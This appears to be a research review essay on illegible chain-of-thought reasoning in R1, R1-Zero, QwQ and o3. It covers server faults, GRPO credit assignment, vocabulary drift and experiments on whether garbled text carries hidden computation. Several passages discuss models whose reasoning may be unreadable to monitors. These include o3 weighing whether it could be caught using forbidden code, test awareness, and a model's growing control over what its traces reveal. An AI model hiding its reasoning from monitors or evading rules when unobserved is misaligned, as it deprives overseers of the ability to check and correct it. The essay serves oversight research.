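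The labels don't support this explanation for Targon and Novita, the two servers in the comparison. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both used fp8, a format with eight bits per number. DeepSeek released R1 in fp8, so the label isn't evidence that either server damaged the model.

nostalgebraist's main argument doesn't depend on the labels. A fault in a server is very unlikely to make a model better at graduate-level science. If R1 makes fewer mistakes on one server than on another, the first is probably running something closer to the model that DeepSeek released. R1 answered incorrectly 40.3% of the time on Targon and 28.8% of the time on Novita.

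About two-thirds of that improvement is an increase in partially correct answers. Fully correct answers rose by only 3.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 questions. The argument therefore rests mostly on the fall in plainly wrong answers, which is big enough to take seriously.

The most garbled traces led to wrong answers more often than the rest. Of the 60 Targon traces that scored 7 or more, 42 led to a wrong answer, compared with about a third of the other Targon traces, going by the published percentages. This does not show that the garbled text caused the errors, because R1 also wrote more of it on harder questions, which it would have been more likely to get wrong anyway.

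To deal with this, nostalgebraist compared the two servers on the same questions. On questions where the three Targon traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on Targon and 48% on Novita. So these questions were hard for R1 even when it wrote clearly, but their difficulty can't explain the 30-point gap between the servers.

The 30-point gap is probably a little larger than the real difference between the servers. nostalgebraist chose these questions because their Targon traces had turned out badly. If some of the garbling was random, a second Targon run on the same questions would have produced fewer bad traces and probably fewer errors. The group must also be fairly small, since only 60 traces scored 7 or more. The comparison over all 100 questions avoids the selection problem, and Novita did better there too.

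Ordinary differences between serving programs seem too small to explain the 11.5-point gap in errors between Targon and Novita. On GPQA Diamond, Pape and colleagues found a gap of 8.6 points between the best and worst programs for the small distilled model and 3.5 points for a larger reasoning model, Qwen3 Thinking 30B. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison because Pape and colleagues kept the answer choices and used greedy decoding.

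Novita may instead have sampled at a lower temperature than Targon. Jose had noticed that low temperatures reduce illegible reasoning. Both runs requested the same settings, but providers don't always apply the settings requested. For example, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a Microsoft engineer who explained that Azure had scored poorly with one open-weight model because its outdated serving software didn't apply the setting for reasoning effort. If Novita did use a lower temperature, its R1 might have written more clearly and made fewer mistakes as a result.

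In that case, the garble could be R1's real behavior at the temperature Jose requested, since DeepSeek had found incoherent text at higher temperatures late in R1's training. Even if it were, Jose's 4.30 would not describe R1 in general. A bad server is still the simpler explanation, especially since nostalgebraist had seen the same kind of nonsense from badly configured servers before. But the rerun doesn't show what was wrong with Targon's server.

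### Jose's reply

Jose called the argument that bad servers had contaminated his results "pretty convincing" and conceded that his paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". He had relied on OpenRouter's labels to choose providers. He wrote that he should have tested R1's accuracy on several providers to find out which ones were serving it properly.

An easy precaution would have been to run a standard benchmark on each provider and compare the scores with those the developer published. This check might miss a mild or intermittent fault, as Anthropic's evaluations did, but it would probably have detected a server that raised R1's error rate by more than ten percentage points.

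Jose also wrote that he had been "much shoddier" than he would have liked, partly because it was his first time presenting results as a paper and he felt all the claims should look substantial and clean. He now thinks he should have published a subset of the results as a "mildly interesting blogpost". He was unsure what to do with the paper.

He still finds some of the results interesting, including his tests of whether models make use of illegible text. He thinks the results for Qwen models are less sensitive to the provider, though he isn't confident of this. He also thinks other work now provides better evidence that outcome-based training can produce strange reasoning, so withdrawing the R1 result doesn't settle that question.

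nostalgebraist had taken the accuracy results as evidence that the garbled text was not helping R1 reach the right answer. Jose objected that illegible reasoning could help a model and still be worse than legible reasoning it could have used instead. A monitor would still have a problem if a model could make more use of some text than the monitor could.

nostalgebraist agreed and explained that the claim had been about legible reasoning as the alternative, not about stopping as soon as the trace became illegible. The rerun supports the narrower claim, because R1 did better on the same questions when it wrote clearly. nostalgebraist suspects that the Targon garble was no use at all, but describes this as a hunch.

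### R1-Zero, QwQ and the missing reference

L. Bernick had planned to test whether R1's answers depended on its illegible reasoning, but also had trouble reproducing Jose's R1 results. Bernick described the problem in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, within days of nostalgebraist's rerun. This gives nostalgebraist's result some independent support. It is weaker evidence than the rerun because a failure to find garbled text can have many causes, while nostalgebraist changed only the provider and also measured accuracy.

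The rerun covered only R1, so Jose's score for R1-Zero may still have the same problem. On his measure, R1 was only slightly more legible than R1-Zero, even though DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on readable examples. Bad servers for both models would explain the similarity. Possibly, DeepSeek's measures against language mixing also did little to reduce garbled text. Running R1-Zero on a server with known accuracy would help decide between these explanations.

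Li and colleagues' language counts suggest that R1-Zero's answers to their English problems did not often contain random tokens. Their program found no language switches in those answers, but tokens drawn more or less at random from DeepSeek's vocabulary would include many Chinese ones, which it would have counted as switches. However, Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which never picks an unlikely token unless the server has computed the probabilities wrongly, and their problems were easier than GPQA's.

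A fault at Targon doesn't affect DeepSeek's own report on R1-Zero, because DeepSeek trained and ran the model itself. But DeepSeek reported language mixing and missing formatting, not random words and symbols. Its report therefore can't make up for the loss of Jose's R1 result, and it shouldn't be cited as evidence that R1-Zero wrote garbled text.

QwQ matters more for the debate because Jose used it to test whether illegible text is useful. It may be less prone to serving faults than R1, as Jose believes, because it is much smaller and easier to run, but this is still untested. Logged runs of QwQ on GPQA also mixed two providers, with 90% of requests going to Nebius in one run and 85% going to DeepInfra in another. If the two providers served the model differently, the mix could have affected both its legibility and its accuracy.

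DeepSeek's own service would have been the natural reference for R1, but it no longer offers the model. In experiments for *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), requests to "deepseek-reasoner", DeepSeek's former name for R1 on its service, returned a newer model, deepseek-v4-flash. So nostalgebraist had no official version to compare with Novita's or Targon's.

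The weights are still public, so researchers could run R1 themselves. At eight bits per parameter, it takes up about 671 gigabytes, so they would need to rent a machine with several large GPUs. They could first check that their copy matches DeepSeek's published benchmark scores, then give it Jose's questions at several temperatures, and do the same for R1-Zero. If garbled text appeared at the recommended temperature on a server that had passed this check, it would be much stronger evidence that the model is the cause than anything in the Targon traces.

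## Shorthand, drifting vocabulary and the training pressures behind them

During training, a model can gradually drop verbs from its notes or start calling its graders "watchers". A badly configured server could explain the garbled text in Jose's R1 traces, but not these habits, which appear wherever the model runs. R1-Zero's reward didn't depend on wording, so any explanation has to show how training can change a model's wording without rewarding or penalizing it.

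### How training reinforces a stray word

Suppose GRPO samples four answers and only one is correct. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. Its trace contains the step that solved the problem and, a few lines earlier, the meaningless token "Schedulers", sampled by chance. Every token gets the advantage of the answer it belongs to, so training gives "Schedulers" the same weight as the decisive step. The probability of "Schedulers" can even increase more, because a token at 0.01% has much more room to rise than a decisive token the model already gave 99%.

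*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that writes database queries. In one query only the selected column was wrong, but a relative of GRPO credited the whole query, including that column, because the credit from other rewards outweighed the penalty for the error. To fix this, the researchers replay each answer with and without the information the checking program used, such as the reference query, and put the advantage mainly on the tokens whose predicted probabilities change. A stray "Schedulers" would presumably get very little credit under this scheme, but DeepSeek used nothing like it for R1-Zero.

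Over many samples, a word that makes no difference should gain nothing on average. Suppose "Schedulers" appears in 100 traces, on questions that the model gets right a quarter of the time. About 25 of those traces will be right and 75 wrong. The upward pushes (25 × 1.73) and the downward pushes (75 × 0.58) each total about 43, so they cancel.

But the split is rarely exactly 25 to 75. About one time in seven, 30 or more of the 100 traces will be right, which leaves a net upward push of at least 11. Later samples don't undo this, because the expected push on a harmless word is zero however common it is. Its frequency therefore wanders, much as a harmless gene variant can become common in a small population by luck. The only forces that pull it back are a loss of accuracy, if the word does some harm, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which was very weak for R1-Zero. A word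 that appears only a few times in all of training may also never get enough samples for chance effects to even out.

A word can also spread because it accompanies success without causing it. If a model tends to write some odd word whenever it checks its work, and checking makes it more accurate, training reinforces the word along with the checking.

Meta's researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained their Code World Model, an open-weight programming model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer at first. It sometimes increased again later, especially on multi-step software engineering tasks, after a few gibberish traces had succeeded and training had reinforced them.

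### Trying to make the traces unreadable

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, published in January 2026, describes a deliberate attempt to produce unreadable reasoning. The researchers did the work in SPAR, a mentorship program for AI safety research. They took the two smallest models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them further with GRPO. Most of the questions were grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, and the rest came from Big-Math, a larger collection that includes some olympiad problems.

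Raising the sampling temperature during training was the most effective way to produce nonsense in the reasoning traces. On GSM8K, several runs at a temperature of 1.5, with a small extra reward for unpredictable text, produced more and more nonsense tokens while accuracy held steady or rose. At 1.3, or without the extra reward, the traces stayed almost entirely normal. On Big-Math, a temperature of 1.5 produced nonsense without the extra reward. After about 64,000 problems, the model had learned to write nonsense, because some appeared even when it was sampled at a temperature of 1. In a problem about planting walnut trees, it wrote "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees after planting." The nonsense mostly replaced filler such as "Next, I", and the model still correctly added 4 and 6.

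At a temperature of 1.5, the sampler draws unlikely tokens so often that the model can hardly avoid them. Training can then favor versions of the model that carry on correctly after nonsense, so that the nonsense does little harm. This seems a better explanation than the tokens being useful, since the steps needed for the answer stayed in plain English between them.

However, chance can't fully explain which tokens emerged, because runs with different random seeds settled on many of the same ones, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate", 并不意味 ("does not mean") and 护身 ("protecting the body"). Something in the starting model or the training setup must favor these tokens. The researchers suggest checking how likely the original model was to produce them, but they haven't done this.

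The researchers also reversed the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, rewarding the model for being different. The model typically solved the problem in readable English and then added junk, which is the easiest way to differ from the starting model without risking the answer. In one case it repeated the characters "!$" for hundreds of tokens. When the researchers lowered the training temperature to 0.3, models with the same incentive often stayed fully readable through two passes over the data. So the incentive seems to have depended on random sampling to produce the first bits of junk.

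Length limits failed to produce working shorthand. The researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model a token budget in the prompt and reduced its reward the further it strayed from that budget. After a short run with a budget of 10 tokens, it still wrote about 270 and got 86.5% of problems right, compared with 88.8% for a budget of 500. After a longer run with a budget of 50, it hit the length but stopped calculating. One problem asked by how many meters runner A beats runner B if A covers 200 meters in 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds. The model wrote that the speeds were known and answered 14. The correct answer is 56, because B takes 25 seconds and so runs 8 meters per second. In a third run, the researchers gradually shrank the budget. The model ended up averaging about 180 tokens, in legible if not always coherent English, but its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

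A commenter on the article, williawa, had the opposite problem while training Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, to forecast events for prediction markets. Its traces kept shrinking because it couldn't reason productively about the questions, so williawa penalized traces outside a set length range. A range of 600 tokens, plus or minus 400, gave normal traces, a target of 1,000 gave strange ones, and a target of about 1,600 gave complete gibberish. Raising the sampling temperature made the traces degrade faster and further. Forcing a model to reason at greater length than it productively can may therefore produce more nonsense than forcing it to be brief. This evidence is anecdotal, since williawa deleted the logs.

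The SPAR researchers call their settings partly unrealistic. No company is likely to train a model at a temperature of 1.5 or reward it for diverging. The high temperature also damaged the final answers, whereas odd vocabulary in OpenAI's models appears mainly in their traces. The SPAR researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, and the arithmetic was so easy that a short, readable calculation was always enough. A larger model working on a problem that takes 20,000 tokens might be under more pressure to abbreviate, or have more chance to learn how.

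### Drift under ordinary training

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, looked for drift without such artificial pressures. They first tried to prove what outcome training allows. They measure a model's drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, P is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for it, and π is the model's distribution. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and π, averaged over prompts. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit when training rewards only the answer, even if accuracy never falls. Drift does have a limit under fine-tuning on examples, because the examples stay at a fixed distance from human writing.

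This first result states the point about R1-Zero's reward mathematically. It implies that a run could drift arbitrarily far, but not that GRPO would cause it to. Sullivan and Koller make this clear and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

Their other, more alarming theorem, that nobody can limit drift without limiting accuracy, holds only because the formula counts right answers as drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and a model writes the same kind of traces but is right 99% of the time. Its drift is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01), or about 1.2 nats. At 99.9% accuracy its drift is about 2.1 nats, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even though every trace is ordinary human prose.

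Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the increase can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people can't solve, a model that keeps to human traces would have to give right answers after wrong reasoning, which would mean its words had changed meaning. But the model could also write correct reasoning that people would understand but rarely think of themselves, as a good textbook does. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning reduces accuracy.

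Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, using a variant of GRPO in some runs and fine-tuning on worked solutions in others, with five random seeds each. To measure legibility, they showed three other small models the beginning of each trace, without the question, and checked how often those models could guess the answer the trace led to.

| Model | Right before training | Right after outcome training | Right after fine-tuning | Legibility difference (outcome training minus fine-tuning) |
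|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The scores before training count a right answer even if the model then went on to invent and answer more questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop, and its traces stayed as legible as those of its fine-tuned version. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and their traces became harder to follow than those of their fine-tuned versions. The gap remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. They conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something new.

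That explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models, and only one of them, Qwen, found the task easy. Some other peculiarity of Qwen could produce the same pattern. Training one model on both an easy task and a hard one would separate the two explanations. The fine-tuned models had also learned from human-written solutions, which gave them an advantage in legibility.

The drift was mild. After outcome training, a Llama model wrote "2 - 25 = 23" to calculate how many jewels someone has if they have two fewer than Aaron's 25. The answer is right, and a reader can guess that the model writes its subtractions backwards. Models trained with different seeds were worse at following each other's traces than the fine-tuned models were, which suggests that the runs drifted in different directions. The SPAR runs, by contrast, often arrived at the same nonsense tokens. The difference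 might come from the starting models or the temperature.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an even subtler change. GRPO made a model use connecting phrases such as "That is" and "This gives" less often than a weaker model did, and favor the stock phrases of a formatted report. A version trained in tandem with the weaker model kept more of these connecting phrases, and the weaker model assigned higher probability to its reasoning. A trace without "This gives" is still readable English, but the reader has to work out how one line leads to the next.

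### Shorthand in a later DeepSeek model

R1-Zero's reward included no penalty for length, and its traces grew longer during training. DeepSeek penalized length when training a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 1a3orn found that this model's traces become more clipped as they go on. In puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the traces started in nearly complete sentences. Later they left out forms of "to be" more often, dropped the spaces after commas and shortened the animal names.

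Token counts by 1a3orn suggest that the model was not inventing a compact language to avoid the length penalty. The penalty depends on tokens, not letters, so abbreviations shaped by it should have used fewer tokens than the full words. But "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, "Fish" is one and "Fs" is two, and "Cat" and "Ct" are one each. A passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, and only 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full.

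1a3orn concludes that the model is imitating the hurried notes of people, who do save effort by leaving out letters. Occasional Chinese in the traces of open models also supports this. One trace contained 也不知到, a misspelling of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The last characters sound alike, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type phonetically, so it must have learned the mistake from people's writing.

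The token counts come from a few short passages, and the length penalty may still have encouraged the model to start writing in note form, since dropping "is" saves a token. But a monitor should cope fairly well with shorthand that resembles people's own, because human readers and language models have both seen a lot of it.

### "Watchers", "vantage" and "Redwood"

OpenAI's o3 shows much stronger changes. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), an article on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied versions of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". As training continued, it used them more often, and they more often meant someone or something outside the task that might be watching or grading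 the model.

A program can flag "illusions" or "overshadow" because they are far more common in the traces than in ordinary text. But a word like "scoreboard" looks normal in a sentence about a game, so Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many traces to notice that its meaning had changed.

"Redwood" is even harder to recognize as shorthand. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was in a test but attributed the test to other organizations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think this may not be a factual mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. If so, someone who read the word literally would misunderstand what the model had inferred. "Redwood" was more frequent than "OpenAI" in five of their tests, and in one of these it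 appeared about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens.

In published counts, the more conspicuous words appear far more often than in ordinary web text. On GPQA's science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often. If a word made up one in every two million words on the web, 60,000 times that rate would be three in every hundred.

Ordinary and odd usage appear in the same trace. In one test, o3 had instructions not to use code for its calculations, and it considered whether anyone could catch it using code anyway. It wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation" in the middle of an argument that is otherwise easy to follow. METR published excerpts from GPT-5 that combine normal notes such as "Now final code steps" with fragments like "Ear illusions".

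R1's traces look very different from o3's. nostalgebraist compared the two models on the same chemistry question about a fluorinated ring. R1 wrote long, fairly repetitive paragraphs of ordinary English, with sentences such as "Perhaps I misread the name," while o3 wrote "But vantage illusions parted." R1-Zero's growing use of "wait" and "mistake" is vocabulary drift only in a weak sense, because the words kept their ordinary meaning and the change is far smaller than those in o3.

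The strangest passages in o3's reasoning may come from safety training rather than outcome training. Schoen reports that long repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer before safety training than in the released model. OpenAI's safety training included fine-tuning on traces, and Schoen thinks this caused most of the increase. Neither Schoen nor nostalgebraist had expected that result. If Schoen is right, reinforcement learning gave o3 its odd vocabulary, and fine-tuning made o3 repeat it at length, even though fine-tuning had made R1 easier to read.

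### Does outcome training cause drift by default?

Schoen argues that outcome training shifts the meanings of words unless a company acts to prevent it, but thinks companies could probably do so at little cost. Schoen doesn't expect models to invent a new language, and compares the likely result to hurried notes on a phone, which make sense only to the person who wrote them.

nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think that OpenAI's models are the exception. On their view, how readable a model's traces end up depends largely on the text it learned from before reinforcement learning, and on how well the company ran the training.

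Schoen's best evidence is the record of o3, because it shows the meanings of words changing during capabilities training alone. Schoen also cites R1-Zero, whose traces DeepSeek found hard to read. R1's clear English isn't evidence against the claim that drift happens by default, since DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write that way.

The reply about R1 is correct, but R1-Zero supports Schoen less than it seems to. DeepSeek did not complain that R1-Zero gave words new meanings, and Jose's illegibility score for it may reflect a faulty server. R1-Zero shows that outcome training can leave a model with habits its developer dislikes. Showing drift would require comparing R1-Zero's vocabulary with V3-Base's, which is possible because DeepSeek has published both models.

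nostalgebraist's strongest point is how unusual o3 is. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others write traces much closer to ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3. nostalgebraist finds even R1-Zero far more readable than o3. If a simple recipe and indifference to wording were enough to produce language like o3's, R1-Zero should have it too.

Schoen answers that nobody outside these companies knows what pressure they put on their models' traces. Schoen suspects that Anthropic shaped Claude's traces, because they lack even mild abbreviations such as "linter complaining", which one would expect from any model under pressure to be brief. nostalgebraist had treated Claude as evidence for the importance of a good start. Anthropic had said that it stopped training directly on traces with its Claude 4.5 models, which still learned from earlier models' traces,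 and their own traces remained readable. But Claude is a poor test for either side, because it later emerged that in some of the training for several recent models, Anthropic had accidentally shown the traces to the program that graded the answers.

OpenAI has also accidentally graded traces during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that this probably had little effect on how well monitors could use the traces. Redwood Research's reviewer wrote in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Still, outsiders can't assume that a recent model's traces developed without such pressure, even if its developer intended to avoid it.

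nostalgebraist objects that this reasoning could protect Schoen's view from any evidence. An unreadable trace would count in its favor, while a readable one would only suggest that the company had intervened. In o3's case, moreover, a known intervention on the traces made them less readable, so one can't assume that hidden pressure always helps. Schoen replies that fine-tuning on safety examples and rewarding a model for pleasant-sounding traces are different kinds of pressure with different effects. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder still to predict what a given company's training will do.

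1a3orn adds that o3 and GPT-5 may be a single case. Companies often start training a new model on traces from an earlier one, and if OpenAI did this with o3, GPT-5 would have inherited "illusions" and "vantage" rather than developing them separately. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. 1a3orn also suspected at first that researchers had picked out the oddest one in a thousand traces, but dropped this suspicion after seeing the frequency figures.

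Both sides are partly right, I think it is fair to say, because they are defending different things.

Some change in wording looks like a normal result of outcome training, since it happened unintentionally in o3, in the small Llama and Gemma models, and when GRPO suppressed certain phrases. But o3's drift looks unusually severe, because R1-Zero had no more protection against drift and nobody has found anything comparable in its traces.

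### System cards in late 2026

The newest system cards add little about wording. Anthropic mentions illegible reasoning in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which could refer to shorthand, drift or something else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that monitors can detect less from Astra's traces than from those of GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes this to the traces being less likely to contain incriminating information, which can be true even of a trace in perfect English. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

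According to the card, Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its trace. This ability grew during reinforcement learning, a trend OpenAI had not seen in previous models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them. It found that Astra's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning increased alongside this control, but it is still investigating the cause.

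## Whether unreadable text carries computation

Outcome training can make a word more common whether or not it helps the model. If a model needs its unreadable passages to reach right answers, removing them will lower its accuracy, and anyone who skips them will miss part of the reasoning. If the passages do nothing, a company can train them away with little loss of accuracy.

### What the text might be doing

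Unreadable text could encode reasoning. In R1's chemistry trace, for example, "guilty ethan" might stand for an intermediate result that the model uses a few lines later. Such a code would have to work the same way each time for the model to recover the result.

The text could also give the model extra processing steps, regardless of its meaning. Every token passes through all the model's layers, and later tokens can draw on the results. If this is how the text helps, a row of dots would work as well as "guilty ethan" once the model had been trained with dots.

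The text could instead be vestigial, meaning that training reinforced it even though the trained model doesn't use it to reach its answers. It may have helped earlier in training, or it may have happened to appear in successful traces.

The last possibility is that the unreadable text is just the result of an error. The sampler may pick a very unlikely token, or a server may miscalculate, and the model then continues generating from the corrupted text.

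| Possibility | Accuracy if someone deletes the text | Accuracy if dots replace it | Accuracy after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | Falls | Falls | Falls, unless the model learns another way to do the same work |
| Extra processing steps | Falls | Holds, once the model is used to dots | Falls if the text is gone, holds if dots replace it |
| Vestigial text | May fall, because the model is used to the text | May fall, for the same reason | Holds |
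| Plain damage | Holds or rises | Holds or rises | Holds or rises |

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose uses "vestigial" differently, to mean tokens that contain no reasoning but still trigger useful processing. The table lists this as extra processing steps. Caleb Biddulph, who coined the term, objected in a comment that he had meant tokens that are of no use to the trained model.

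Jose suggests a mechanism for his version, based on research in which reinforcement learning sometimes worked better when it ignored the 80% of tokens that the model was most certain about. The most important tokens tended to be those that lead from one line of reasoning to the next. He suggests that heavy training could make a model depend on these connecting tokens and neglect the text around them. That might explain why the surrounding text decays, but nobody has shown that the garbled tokens are the connecting ones.

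### Better than no text, or better than readable text

Whether a garbled passage is useful depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly if it stops before the passage, 50% if it writes the passage, and 60% if it writes plain English instead. The passage helps compared with stopping, but a company could make this model both clearer and more accurate by getting it to write plain English.

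*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* compared R1's garbled traces only with readable ones. Jose compared unreadable text with no text, in a test on QwQ.

### Cutting QwQ's traces short

QwQ answered much worse when it had only the readable parts of a trace than when it had the whole trace. If everything useful were in the readable parts, it should have answered about as well with those alone. Jose concludes that the unreadable parts are useful to the model.

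To test this, he split each trace into 5,000-character chunks, usually five to ten per trace, and cut it where the chunks began to score 6 or more for illegibility. He then prefilled QwQ with the part before the cut, closed the reasoning section and forced the model to answer immediately. When he let QwQ continue reasoning instead, it very often wrote at least as much as he had removed.

Incorrect answers rose by 36%. Jose's article doesn't specify whether this is a relative or a percentage-point increase, though "a 36% increase in incorrect answers" reads more naturally as relative. If QwQ had been wrong on 40% of questions with its full traces, a relative increase would bring that to about 54% and a percentage-point increase to 76%, either of which would be a large drop in accuracy.

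The first premise is the weak one because the cut removes every readable sentence after the first unreadable chunk, along with the unreadable text. A commenter pointed out that a model could write some nonsense, recover, and then do the decisive step in plain English. Cutting before the nonsense would then lower accuracy even if the nonsense contributed nothing to the answer. The cut also tends to remove the end of the trace, where a model usually settles on its answer.

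The cut also puts QwQ in an unfamiliar situation, because it normally answers after a finished trace, not one that stops halfway through. In an example from Biddulph, a model that judged loan applications scored 99.5% when it wrote out reasoning he considered useless, but 81.3% when it had to answer immediately. He thinks the missing text simply confused it.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) offer cleaner evidence of the same effect in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to write a separate trace for each of two math questions. In one version of the training, the first trace ended up with almost no content. Removing it still lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy fully. The model therefore needed something in that position, regardless of what it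 was.

Jose expected some loss from unfamiliarity, citing earlier work that found a loss of about 3% to 4% in models trained on paraphrased traces. But QwQ had no chance to adapt to the cut, as those models could to the paraphrases during training, so the comparison probably underestimates how much accuracy a sudden cut would remove.

In reply to the criticism, Jose repeated the test with 500-character chunks and got similar results. This addresses the worry that a 5,000-character chunk might contain a lot of readable text and only a little nonsense, but the test still removes any readable text after the cut. If a 40,000-character trace becomes garbled at character 22,000, the large chunks put the cut at 20,000 and remove the last 20,000 characters, while the small chunks put it at 22,000 and still remove 18,000. If the model recovered at character 23,000, both versions would remove everything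 it wrote afterwards.

Jose's result shows that QwQ's accuracy depends on the later part of its traces, but not that it depends on the unreadable text in them. To separate the two, he could have cut fully readable traces at similar points and forced an answer. If those lost as much accuracy, the loss would come from stopping early.

### Comparing traces for the same question

In his other test, Jose sampled 100 traces from QwQ for each question, left them uncut, and measured the correlation between legibility and correctness. Because he compared traces for the same question, the question's difficulty couldn't produce a correlation by itself. The average correlation was 0.061, which he treats as close to zero. He concludes that illegible reasoning isn't generally more effective than ordinary language.

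A correlation of 0.061 is small but could still matter a little. If legibility scores are roughly normally distributed, then on a question that QwQ gets right half the time, the more legible half of the traces would be right about five percentage points more often than the other half. This is slight evidence in favor of readable text. Jose also notes that the correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others. Some of that variation is expected, because with only 100 traces a correlation can easily vary by 0.1 or 0.2 by chance.

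This result counts against the idea that illegible text is a powerful private code, which should have made illegible traces more successful. It is still consistent with the text giving the model extra processing steps and working as well as English, or being vestigial and not affecting the answer. The test also doesn't establish cause. If QwQ writes more nonsense when an attempt is going badly, that would partly hide any benefit of the nonsense.

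*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that harder questions produced more illegible text, even after adjusting for the length of the traces. This pattern would appear if the model used a code for difficult problems, but also if it were just less sure what to write next and so gave more probability to unsuitable tokens.

L. Bernick tried a third approach, also with QwQ. Bernick prefilled a complete trace, sampled several answers, and compared their accuracy with QwQ's average on the same question without a prefill. Less legible traces led to more right answers, which seemed to support Jose, but the effect disappeared once Bernick controlled for length.

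Longer traces have more room for nonsense and also contain more ordinary reasoning, which may fully explain the effect. However, controlling for length could also remove a real benefit, because unreadable text might help by making the trace longer and giving the model more tokens to compute with. Bernick's result therefore counts against encoded reasoning but doesn't rule out a benefit from extra processing steps. It is also fairly weak evidence, because Bernick described it only in a comment, without figures, and had doubts about the judge's scores.

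### Retraining a model without the text

Biddulph proposed an experiment that would let the model get used to the change:

1. Sample traces and answers from the original model.
2. Delete the illegible tokens, or replace them with dots in case the model was using them as extra processing steps.
3. Fine-tune the model on the edited traces, together with the original answers.
4. Measure its accuracy.

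If accuracy recovers after the unreadable text is deleted, the model didn't need the text. If accuracy recovers only when dots replace the text, the model needed the tokens but not their content. If accuracy falls in both cases, the text probably carried information.

The experiment would also need two control groups. One copy of the model should train on the unedited traces, because fine-tuning can change accuracy by itself. Another should train on traces with an equal amount of readable text removed instead, to measure how much deleting any text lowers accuracy. Even with these controls, if accuracy held up after the unreadable text was deleted, that would show only that the model can manage without it. The original model might still have used the text, and the retrained model might have learned to do the same computation elsewhere.

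Another commenter predicted, with 90% confidence, that deleting the illegible text and retraining would lower accuracy by no more than 3% for any of the models Jose had studied. The commenter thought more careful deletion could bring the loss below 1%. Jose guessed that the loss would exceed 3% for traces at least as illegible as those of OpenAI's o3, though he expected it to be smaller than in his cutting test. Both predictions could be right, since Jose's study didn't include o3 and many of the traces he studied were fairly legible.

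They also disagreed about how easy the editing would be. The commenter thought a well-prompted language model could strike out the nonsense and leave the useful words. Jose had asked a Claude model to explain one garbled passage, but it only reported being confused. He also pointed out that "watchers" looks like nonsense to a reader who hasn't seen it in o3's other traces. Deleting it would remove a meaningful word, and any resulting loss of accuracy would look like evidence that nonsense is useful.

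Jose wanted to run a version of this experiment but never did, and nobody else appears to have published one. The closest work is probably *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), which removed up to 30% of the tokens from reasoning traces and then rated what was left. Most traces had minor damage, such as missing punctuation or function words, but kept the key steps and intermediate quantities. At the heaviest pruning, 67.1% of traces were directly usable for training another model, and the rest needed only minor cleanup. However, the paper compressed ordinary reasoning, so its results don't show what garbled tokens do.

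Much readable text is dispensable too, so being useless would not distinguish R1's garbled passages from much of its English. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to math questions. Removing half of the steps barely hurt performance.

### Dots, numbers and animal names

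Research on filler tokens directly tests whether meaningless text can help a model. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that a model could solve some problems better after writing a string of dots. The dots helped only when the researchers had trained the model to use them, and only on problems whose parts the model could work on in parallel.

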